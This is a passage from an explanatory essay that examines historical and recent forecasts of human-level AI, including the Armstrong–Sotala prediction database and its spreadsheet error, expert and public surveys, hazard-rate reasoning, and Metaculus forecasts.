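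"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) judges the predictions in the Dartmouth proposal very wrong and says that nobody had yet accomplished any of the tasks it listed. That is now out of date, at least for language. The verdict also depends on how one reads the prediction. The proposal gave no date for human-level AI, and its promise of a significant advance on one or more problems was modest. A grader can only score what the organisers wrote, but they probably hoped for more. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought, which is good evidence of those hopes.

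The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected the current optimism to end the same way. He thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language because people use context to resolve it. He also thought that recognising objects depends on unconscious processes unlike anything programs then did. Armstrong and colleagues call these points astoundingly prescient and say he was often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but, after reading it, largely agreed with them.

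Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Muehlhauser about how wrong Dreyfus was. They fault Dreyfus for writing that a boundary "may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and for looking to "non-digital automata" in the long run. By 2014 ordinary digital computers had beaten the best humans at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely and meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. On that reading his claim holds up much better, since the systems that later mastered language learned from data instead. Armstrong and colleagues rightly refuse to count Dreyfus's own later reinterpretations in his favour, but Muehlhauser bases his reading on the 1965 text.

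Armstrong and colleagues treat the two cases as a warning, because a sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the computer scientists over an outsider with no training in the subject. But the cases are weak evidence for trusting outsiders in general, since people remember Dreyfus largely because he turned out to be right. The librarian Mortimer Taube, who attacked AI in 1961, was also right to doubt the optimists, but few people study his reasons. Muehlhauser read Taube's attack and found its main arguments, including one from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, unpersuasive.

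### Why a list of failures can't give a hit rate

Remembering mainly the failed predictions can make forecasters seem wrong more often than they were. Boys Who Cried AI, a recent archive, includes only forecasts that "the calendar has already refuted" and those still open. A version with 34 entries marks 20 as closed, all of them incorrect, and 14 as open. The archive would contain the same 20 failures even if another 80 forecasts had come true, so it shows that prominent people have been wrong about AI, but not how often.

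The archive's compilers also had to decide what each person had predicted. They print the disputed Minsky quotation from 1970 without comment. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". Boys Who Cried AI gives this prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it as failed, though Ng did not name a year.

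Adding the successful predictions would help with forecasts about chess or jobs, but it can't produce a useful hit rate for dates of human-level AI. Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that has passed is wrong, so even a complete collection would show only failures. The correct predictions so far, which people rarely quote, are those that AI would not arrive by a certain year, like the 26 answers in Michie's poll.

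Lists of failed predictions also make forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did, because predictions with short horizons fail first. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary case like this one. Suppose equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and it has not arrived by the end of 2010. Half of the failed predictions then have a ten-year horizon, although only a third of all the predictions did. The same bias affects any comparison between the 15 failed predictions in the original database and the full list.

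## Do experts and laypeople give the same dates?

The best-known result from the database of past predictions, that AI experts and laypeople give much the same dates, came from a misread spreadsheet column and is unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala reported it in 2012, after labelling 62 of their 95 timeline predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones, and graphs of the two sets of horizons looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that, for timelines, there seemed to be no such thing as an AI expert. Both have since accepted the spreadsheet error, which made the expert and non-expert labels wrong.

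### Why experts might do no better than laypeople

The result was easy to believe because psychologists had already studied when expert judgement tends to be good. Armstrong and Sotala summarised work by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein as a list of task properties that affect the quality of expert judgement. The table applies the most relevant ones to forecasting human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting human-level AI |
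|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get no feedback | Feedback usually takes decades |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable | Progress may depend on new ideas |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement | Many predictions rest on the predictor's feelings |
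| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts | Some forecasters do this, but many don't |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People do expect errors |

Feedback is one of the most important conditions for good expert judgement. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts learns how far to trust a hunch. Someone who predicted in 2000 that AI would arrive in 2040 still doesn't know whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala thought that tolerance for errors was the only condition that clearly favoured AI forecasters.

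Forecasters can improve their chances by building a model, making interim predictions, or practising on related questions that resolve sooner, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many did none of these. Others argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This argument assumes that AI needs only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning hard work and money, which people can forecast fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd. The argument fails if AI also needs new insights, because it is much harder to predict when those will come. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012.

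There are also reasons to expect some skill. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study, but notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. AI performance in games and computer vision had followed similar trends, which researchers could use in their forecasts. Combining many people's predictions also tends to give a better forecast than picking one person at random, so AI researchers could be useful forecasters as a group even if they are poor ones individually.

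Even if experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, laypeople may be worse. Armstrong and Sotala note that laypeople face all the same difficulties, and that readers have no reason to trust a layperson's unexplained judgement. They suggest reading lay predictions without knowing who wrote them or, if that's impossible, asking whether the argument would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

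### The misread column

Grace found the error in 2016 by looking at the public spreadsheet. The paper compared experts with non-experts, but the spreadsheet had no column for that distinction. It recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, under eight headings that included "causal model", "philosophical argument", "expert authority" and "unclear". The "expert authority" heading had 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and the other headings had 33 in total. Sotala agreed that the paper had probably counted the "expert authority" predictions as the experts' predictions.

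"Expert authority" described the basis of the prediction and not the person who made it. Judging from the comments in the spreadsheet, Grace thought it covered experts who relied on their own intuition without further explanation, and also laypeople who relied on experts. The paper had therefore compared these two mixed groups:

| | Counted as expert | Counted as non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actual experts | Those who gave no reasons beyond their own judgement | Those who gave an argument or a model |
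| Other people | Those who relied on experts | Those who relied on anything else |

The "non-expert" group also included restatements of earlier predictions and some unclear cases.

Grace lists five people with several entries, including Kurzweil, and all five appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Kurzweil could count as an expert when he relied on his own judgement and as a non-expert when he cited trends in hardware. The non-experts also included the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation in Life.

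In AI Impacts' version of the post, Grace estimates that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and that another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. The labels were therefore somewhat related to expertise, but mistakes like these tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose laypeople's horizons were on average twenty years longer than experts'. If three in ten people in each group were mislabelled, but were typical of the group they belonged in, the averages would differ by only eight years.

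Sotala replied to Grace on his website that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to the false conclusion. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had published the data, which allowed Grace to find the error. He also argued that three other lines of evidence still supported the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting timelines: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be very hard to develop.

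Disagreement among experts is the best of these arguments. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. The failed predictions are weaker evidence, since no date for human-level AI could have proved right yet. None of the three arguments is based on a comparison of experts with laypeople, so although they may justify distrusting experts, they can't replace the lost evidence that the two groups make similar predictions.

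The original claim still circulates. The website of Canada's Future Skills Centre reproduces Armstrong and Sotala's abstract uncorrected, including the statement that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Sarma and colleagues cite the paper in their 2026 review for a different finding, about how far ahead people predict AI. They warn that the dataset was limited but don't mention the error.

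### Sorting the predictors again

AI Impacts sorted the people in its revised list by apparent field. The table shows each group's median minPY, or "more likely than not" year, for statements made since 2000, using figures from *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Statements | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
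| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The most optimistic AGI researchers predicted AI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic researchers in the rest of AI, but among the least optimistic the gap was at least sixty years. Armstrong added his own count to Grace's post, finding that 54% of AGI researchers and 47% of futurists had predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. Half of that last group predicted it would take more than 75 years, compared with 8% of AGI researchers.

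The percentages are less precise than they look. The 13% is probably one person out of eight, judging by the sizes of the groups. AI Impacts also gives the median of 2101 as 2062 elsewhere. It did not check whether AGI researchers had made their statements earlier than the other groups, which would give them earlier dates even if they expected AI to take the same number of years.

The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the most credible, because those groups are larger and surveys have found a similar difference. The comparison with "everyone else" is much weaker. That group's six statements don't really represent the public, because they came from people who chose to comment publicly on when AI would arrive, and people with unusual views are more likely to do that. In the survey at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 conference, people working in computer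 science and those from other parts of academia gave fairly similar dates, although AI Impacts had not examined those results closely.

### Do experts know more, or are they more optimistic?

AGI researchers may give early dates because of what they know, or because of the optimism that drew them to the field. AI Impacts assumes that a person's prediction depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and views about the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to enter a field, its members will give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people outside it.

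For example, suppose 100 students know equally little about AI, and their guesses are spread evenly from 2030 to 2130, with a median of 2080. If the twenty with the earliest guesses become AGI researchers, the researchers' median will be 2040 and the others' will be 2090, though nobody has learned anything. The researchers' median is forty years earlier than the median for all 100, while the others' is only ten years later because they are the larger group. A survey of all 100 would still give 2080, but a survey of only the researchers would give 2040, and public predictions would also skew early if the researchers made most of them.

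AI Impacts estimates that this bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, which are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. But the gaps set an upper limit only if knowledge doesn't push dates in the opposite direction. If learning about AI makes people more cautious, selection could make AGI researchers' dates thirty years earlier while their knowledge made them ten years later, leaving a gap of only twenty years.

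Comparing people who have already chosen their careers can't separate these explanations. A better test would ask students for a date before they choose a field and again some years later. The bias should also be smaller when forecasters use an explicit method that others can check, since their general optimism then has less influence on the answer.

Groups that give different dates can be equally accurate. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, the median date from AGI researchers in the table will be nine years too early, and the median from other AI researchers will be nine years too late. Groups with the same median can also differ greatly in accuracy. If everyone in one group says 2040, while half of another group says 2020 and half says 2060, both medians are 2040. But if AI arrives that year, everyone in the first group will be right and everyone in the second will be off by twenty years.

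Similar horizons are even less informative because people made the predictions in different years. A prediction that AI was twenty years away meant 1985 if made in 1965, which was wrong, and 2030 if made in 2010, which may be right. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged in 2012 that experts could be more accurate than laypeople even though the graphs of their predictions looked alike.

### Surveys of experts and the public

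Surveys that put the same question to experts and laypeople have had conflicting results about which group expects AI sooner. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The table shows the median year by which each group gave this a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

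| Chance of AI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The readers' dates for AI were more than twenty years earlier than the experts' at the 50% level, and about fifty years earlier at the 90% level. The experts' 90% dates are rough, because the answer sheet listed no years past 2100, only "after 2100" and "never". Still, the readers gave earlier dates at all three levels, and the samples were much larger than the groups in the database.

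These readers were not typical members of the public, though. About 85% of the site's readers had a university degree. Walsh recruited respondents through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players and about research on how many jobs machines could take over. People already interested in AI were presumably more likely to complete the survey, and respondents had just read about one of AI's successes.

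Whether experts and laypeople agree also depends on who counts as an expert. Walsh's readers gave dates decades earlier than Walsh's own experts did, but their median date for a 50% chance was almost the same as the 2040 median in Müller and Bostrom's survey a few years earlier. Walsh points out that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, where 64% of the delegates took part, compared with 31% of everyone invited. The conference respondents also tended to give earlier dates than the others, and only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited AI researchers.

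In newer surveys, the public expects slower progress than experts do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, members of the US public and superforecasters, who are people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* covers the first three rounds, from 2025. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest.

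One exception was a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose it as the best description of events. The public's average estimate was 26%, compared with 23% for experts. The institute originally reported these figures as the chance that the scenario would happen, but revised its report after readers pointed out the difference.

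In the April and May 2026 round, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI and experts gave 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary has no AGI date for the public, but it compares all three groups on the narrower question of when AI will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

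| Group | Median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median date for eight-hour software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2050 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 2028 |
| Public | Not given | 2037 |

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds a good deal. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The dozen or so experts who answered gave 45.5%. The 2022 and 2026 questions are too different to compare directly, but superforecasters were clearly more sceptical than experts in 2022 and no longer were by 2026. On the tournament's shorter-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

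It isn't clear why Walsh's readers expected AI sooner than experts did, while LEAP's public expects slower progress than experts do. The samples are very different, since Walsh recruited people through an article about AI and LEAP weights its public responses to match the US population. Experts have also moved towards earlier dates. The median in the large survey of AI researchers went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. If most of the public paid less attention to recent progress, experts' forecasts could have become earlier than the public's. Even so, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median member of the public expected substantial advances by 2030, as did the median economist, AI company employee, AI policy researcher and accurate forecaster.

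LEAP also provides some evidence on whether optimists are more likely to go into AI. If they are, people who work in the industry should expect faster progress than economists do. In the first three rounds, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that such selection has little effect on the panel's forecasts, but most of the questions were about events by 2030 or 2040, and AGI researchers were not a separate group.

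## Has AI always been fifteen to twenty-five years away?

The saying that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away has some support in the database of past predictions, but almost two-thirds of the entries don't fit it. Armstrong and Sotala tested it as a "folk theorem" about AI forecasts and thought the evidence favoured it. Of their 95 timeline predictions, 34 (36%) had horizons of 16 to 25 years. These included 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert, but a spreadsheet error mixed up the two groups, so only the pooled figure is worth using.

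The saying that AI has "always" been fifteen to twenty-five years away implies that the predicted date keeps receding, so that people in 1970 expected AI around 1990 and people in 2010 expected it around 2030. Finding many predictions of AI in fifteen to twenty-five years is not enough to show this, because most of them could come from the same few years.

### How strong is the cluster?

If the 95 horizons were spread evenly from one to fifty years, a ten-year window would contain 20% of them. The window from 16 to 25 years contains 36%. Chance could easily produce a difference of nine or ten points in a sample of this size, but this one is 16 points, so it is probably real. However, some people appear in the list more than once, so their entries aren't independent.

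The predictions were never likely to be spread evenly, though. Few people will say AI is three years away when nothing they can point to looks close, and few bother to name a date a century off, so some range in between was bound to be popular. The fifteen-to-twenty-five-year window also includes two round numbers, twenty and twenty-five.

Armstrong's rule of recording the midpoint of a range may have added to the cluster. If he read "within forty years" as a range, he would have recorded it as twenty years, which falls inside the cluster. Armstrong and Sotala don't say how many entries are midpoints, so we can't tell how much of the cluster the rule explains.

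Armstrong recounted in 2016, after Grace had found the spreadsheet error. He used AI Impacts' four groups and its "more likely than not" years, which don't depend on midpoints. This time, 36% of all the predictions had horizons of 10 to 25 years. That is the same percentage as in the original count, but the window is about 50% wider, so the predictions are less concentrated, at about 2.4% per year of the window instead of 3.6%.

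The cluster is densest among AGI researchers and futurists, so the saying fits them much better than it fits mainstream AI researchers. The mainstream researchers were only slightly more likely to give a horizon of 10 to 25 years (27%) than one of more than 75 years (23%). Armstrong thought that every group except "other" still favoured the 10-to-25-year range, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

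### Did the date recede?

AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and its horizon. The correlation would have been −1 if everyone had named the same calendar year, because horizons would have shrunk by one year every year, and about 0 if horizons had nothing to do with the year of writing. At 0.13, the year of writing accounts for less than 2% of the variation in horizons. Even this small correlation may be an accident, because one extreme entry, such as the 2012 prediction of AI in 3012, could produce most of it.

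This looks like good evidence that the date recedes. Predictions from before and after 2000 also have similar horizons. The share of predictors who expected AI within a given number of years differs between the two groups by at most 15 percentage points, and AI Impacts thought a gap that size could easily be chance. The median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones.

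But AI Impacts also points out that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so similar horizons are not surprising. Over such a short period, it is hard to tell whether people were predicting the same date or the same number of years ahead. Anyone who predicted AI in 2030 from 2005 to 2014 gave a horizon of 16 to 25 years. The median date in Armstrong's coding is 2030. If many people in those years chose 2030 because it is a round number, their predictions would cluster at about twenty years even though nobody's date had moved later.

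We can only tell these possibilities apart by looking at the older predictions, and there are few of them. The revised list includes pre-2000 predictions from only 18 people: seven AI researchers, eight futurists and three others. The six earliest predictions all have horizons shorter than the list's median of thirty years, but Michie's 1972 poll, the best evidence of what the field as a whole thought at the time, has a median of fifty years. So people did not always predict twenty years, and the claim that they did depends on very few entries.

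Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead "regardless of when asked". They also warn that the dataset is limited, and it has too few entries from its early decades to show what people would have predicted then.

### The fifteen failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust current predictions. By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the database's predictions had passed. Most of those predictions were made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. A graph of how far ahead they placed AI had an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for the other predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases and errors.

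The comparison can't support this, because predictions with short horizons fail first. By 2012, a prediction made in 1960 could have failed if its horizon was up to about fifty years, one made in 1990 only if its horizon was about twenty years or less, and one made in 2005 only if its horizon was less than seven years.

Suppose that in 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, five people each year predicted that AI would arrive in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years respectively. Twenty years is no more common than any other prediction. The table shows what a researcher would have found in 2012.

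| Year of prediction | Predicted dates already past | Predicted dates still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 | None |
| 1970 | 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 | 2020 |
| 1980 | 1990, 2000, 2010 | 2020, 2030 |
| 1990 | 2000, 2010 | 2020, 2030, 2040 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 |

Fifteen of the 25 predictions have failed, the same number as in the real database. Their median horizon is twenty years, while the median for the predictions still open is forty. The failures have shorter horizons only because the longer predictions have not yet come due, but a researcher who looked only at the failures would conclude that people who get AI wrong tend to say "twenty years".

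In the real database, this selection removes nearly all the recent predictions but hardly affects the oldest. None of those made before the 1990s had a horizon of more than fifty years, and most had come due by 2012. The failed group therefore consists mostly of old predictions, and its resemblance to the full list shows again that old and new predictions have similar horizons. The 15 failures are also among the 95 predictions in the full list, so the comparison is partly between the failures and themselves.

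The similarity between the failed predictions and the full list would be alarming only if a prediction's horizon were related to its accuracy. Testing this would require correct predictions to compare with the failed ones, and there were none. Half of the dates in Armstrong's coding fall in 2030 or earlier, so many more predictions will soon come due. Unless AI arrives first, these will fail too, and the failed group will resemble the full list even more because it will make up half of it.

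### Why might people keep saying twenty years?

Armstrong and Sotala discuss the idea that "about twenty years away" is a safe prediction for people who work on AI. It is soon enough for them to gain credit for work that will matter, but far enough away that they won't be proved wrong while still working.

This fits the recount, in which predictions cluster most among AGI researchers and futurists, who have the most to gain from AI seeming close. But they would give the same dates if they were sincerely optimistic. A date twenty years away isn't particularly safe either, because a researcher who is 35 now will be 55 when it arrives. If people were protecting their careers, younger predictors should choose longer horizons than older ones, but AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and horizon.

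Recent forecasts fit the idea even less well. The heads of AI companies have a great deal to gain from AGI seeming close, and many of them give dates so near that they will be embarrassed within a few years if they are wrong. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Survey respondents get no public credit for their dates, yet the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 24 years away. So people can choose a date about twenty years away even when they have no reputation to protect.

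Publication bias leaves too few long-range predictions on the list. This makes the middle of the range look more crowded, but it can't explain why the typical predicted date would keep moving later.

#### A constant chance every year

A predicted date can also recede without anyone being biased. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has the same chance, *h*, of being made each year until it is made. This chance is called the hazard rate. The chance that AI has still not arrived after *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

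With a hazard rate of 3.4% a year, the chance that AI won't arrive within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or almost exactly 50%, so the median wait is twenty years. If twenty years pass without AI arriving, the chance for the following year is still 3.4%, so the median wait is still twenty years.

| Years already waited | Chance of having to wait this long | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 years |
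| 20 | 50% | 20 years |
| 50 | 18% | 20 years |
| 70 | 9% | 20 years |

Someone who believed that AI always had an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years would have given a median date of 1980 in 1960, 2000 in 1980, and 2020 in 2000. Each forecast would have been reasonable, though critics would have accused them of pushing the date back every time it arrived. Under this belief, the chance of no AI in fifty years is 18%, and the chance of all three dates passing without it is about one in eight. Neither chance is very small, so a long run of failed twenty-year forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

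The assumption is sensible if AI requires new ideas, which could come at any time, but not if it requires a known amount of work, because each year's work should shorten the horizon. Someone who expects AI when computers reach a certain speed should keep roughly the same date from one year to the next, unless they learn something new about computers or the brain.

A constant hazard rate also explains only why the horizon stays the same, not why it is twenty years. A rate of 1% a year gives a median wait of 69 years, and a rate of 10% gives less than seven. A twenty-year median requires a rate near 3.4%, and something else has to explain why so many people would settle on that rate.

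Nobody knows the rate, however, and waiting provides evidence about it. Imagine a forecaster in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, who thinks the annual rate is equally likely to be 3.4% or 1%. Their median wait is about 35 years. The chance of seventy years without AI is 49% at the lower rate and 9% at the higher, so by 2026 the forecaster should be about 85% sure that the rate is 1%, and their median wait should have grown to about 57 years. Waiting alone should therefore lengthen a sensible forecaster's horizon. If the horizon stays at twenty years for decades, the forecaster has either seen enough progress to offset the years without AI or failed to count those years as evidence.

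Recent group forecasts are close to a constant hazard rate. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported forecasts of a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says the survey also implied a 25% chance by the early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the 2026 expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the panel's dates assume that AGI does arrive by then. The table compares these figures with constant rates chosen to give the same median dates: 2.9% a year for the survey and 2.1% for the panel.

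| Forecast | Stated | With a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey: 10% chance | 2027 | 2027 |
| 2023 survey: 25% chance | Early 2030s | 2033 |
| 2023 survey: 50% chance | 2047 | 2047 |
| 2026 panel: 25% chance | 2039 | 2036 |
| 2026 panel: 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| 2026 panel: 75% chance | 2065 | 2068 |
| 2026 panel: chance before 2100 | 80% | 79% |

The experts themselves may not believe in a constant rate. The survey figures average widely differing answers, and combining some very early dates with some very late ones can produce this shape even if no respondent holds that view. But if the groups' forecasts do behave this way, and nothing happens to change them, experts in 2036 will again say that AI is more than twenty years away.

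Wiblin argues that the AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses, and that at current growth rates it will have little left to take by about 2032. Progress would then depend on making more chips, which is slower. If he is right, the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high until the early 2030s and lower after that, so people still waiting in 2033 should give longer horizons than they do now.

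### Surveys since 2016

The large surveys of AI researchers give a better test of whether the predicted date recedes, because similar groups answered nearly the same questions in each survey. The table shows the median dates that Grace and colleagues report for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and for machines being able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Horizon | Every occupation | Horizon |
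|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The predicted date in the "every task" column stayed almost the same from the 2016 survey to the 2022 survey, so the horizon shrank by about a year for each year that passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

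The 2016 and 2022 horizons were also well outside the range of fifteen to twenty-five years, so the saying was wrong about these researchers until the 2023 survey, when their median entered the range. The predicted dates for automating every occupation have never been close to that range, and in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys they moved 28 years later.

The 2023 result depends on how the survey asked the question, and only one of the two formats gave a median horizon within the range. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and named the years, and their median was 17 years. The other half got fixed years and named the probabilities, and their median was 34. The 24-year figure combines the two. Even the 34-year horizon was shorter than the combined one in the 2022 survey, so the shift towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than the 24-year figure.

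The headline date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the numerical effect of using the median of the curves instead as high, but gives very low confidence that this would be an improvement. There is therefore no obviously correct headline date.

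The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Among 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then. The researchers seem unlikely to have worked out their dates for human-level AI from these milestones, since most of those 18 moved later after 2016 while the date for human-level AI moved earlier.

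Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a newer survey, from 2024, "should be out soon". She was replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a forum post asking for recent results. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047, then 21 years away, as the median from the most recent large survey.

The expert panel's median of 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047 also fall in the range, at 24 and 21 years. So in 2026 several of the most careful group forecasts put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, unlike the large surveys of 2016 and 2022. If the saying is right, forecasters in 2036 will give dates in the 2050s or around 2060, rather than keep their present dates, which will then be only 11 to 14 years away.

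### Forecasts on Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus, an online platform that anyone can join, left the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range some time ago. Metaculus has two long-running questions on AI's arrival. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* is about a single system that can do several things an educated person can. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of a college admission test from an image and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) has stricter requirements, including robotics.

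| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | — | About 2070 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | — |
| 2023 | January 2026 | — |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | — |
| Start of 2025 | — | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| January 2026 | — | November 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Median forecasts of AI's arrival have not stayed a constant number of years away. The median for general AI was fifty years away in 2020 and about four years away in July 2026. The median for weakly general AI was about twenty years away in 2022, in the middle of the traditional range, and moved almost 17 years closer within about a year.

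Since 2023, however, the forecast date for weakly general AI has again moved later. The earlier median forecast, January 2026, passed with the question still open, and by July 2026 the median was twenty months later. The expected wait still fell, from about three years to a little over one, but by less than the time that had passed.

Sarma and colleagues warn that these dates are probably earlier than dates for human-level AI would be. A platform has to write criteria that someone can check, which usually means a narrower and easier target. People who choose to forecast on the site may also differ from AI researchers in general. The four-year horizon therefore contradicts the panel's 24 years less directly than it seems to. But a different definition can't explain why the Metaculus medians themselves moved so far.

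The swings in forecasts since the start of 2025 had identifiable causes. Wiblin attributes the early dates to OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many people hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them better at tasks such as booking a flight. When that mostly didn't happen in 2025, forecasters moved their dates later, and the Metaculus median for general AI slipped by more than two years.

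Timelines soon shortened again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) lists the evidence that changed his mind, including coding agents that could finish substantial projects and AI companies' rapidly growing revenue. He also withdrew the part of his earlier argument that said progress was becoming too expensive to continue, because a new analysis found that AI's costs relative to human labour had not risen. His expected date moved about a year closer, which he thought was typical of the people he reads. Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions within 18 months, and can explain why, are not simply repeating that AI is twenty years away, though Wiblin admits that opinion in the field also shifts with its mood.

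In Wiblin's account, people in the AI industry who think superintelligence is still 15, 20 or 25 years away are now the sceptics, while others think it might arrive in 2028. In the database, forecasts of 15 to 25 years were most common among AGI researchers, who were the field's optimists.

A prediction with a short horizon can still be hard to check. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report*, whose last prediction for the following twelve months was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI, while the expert panel that expects it around 2050 defined it before forecasting. Benaich's date will arrive more than twenty years before the panel's, but assessors will have to decide for themselves what he meant by AGI.

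## Do people date AI just before their own deaths?

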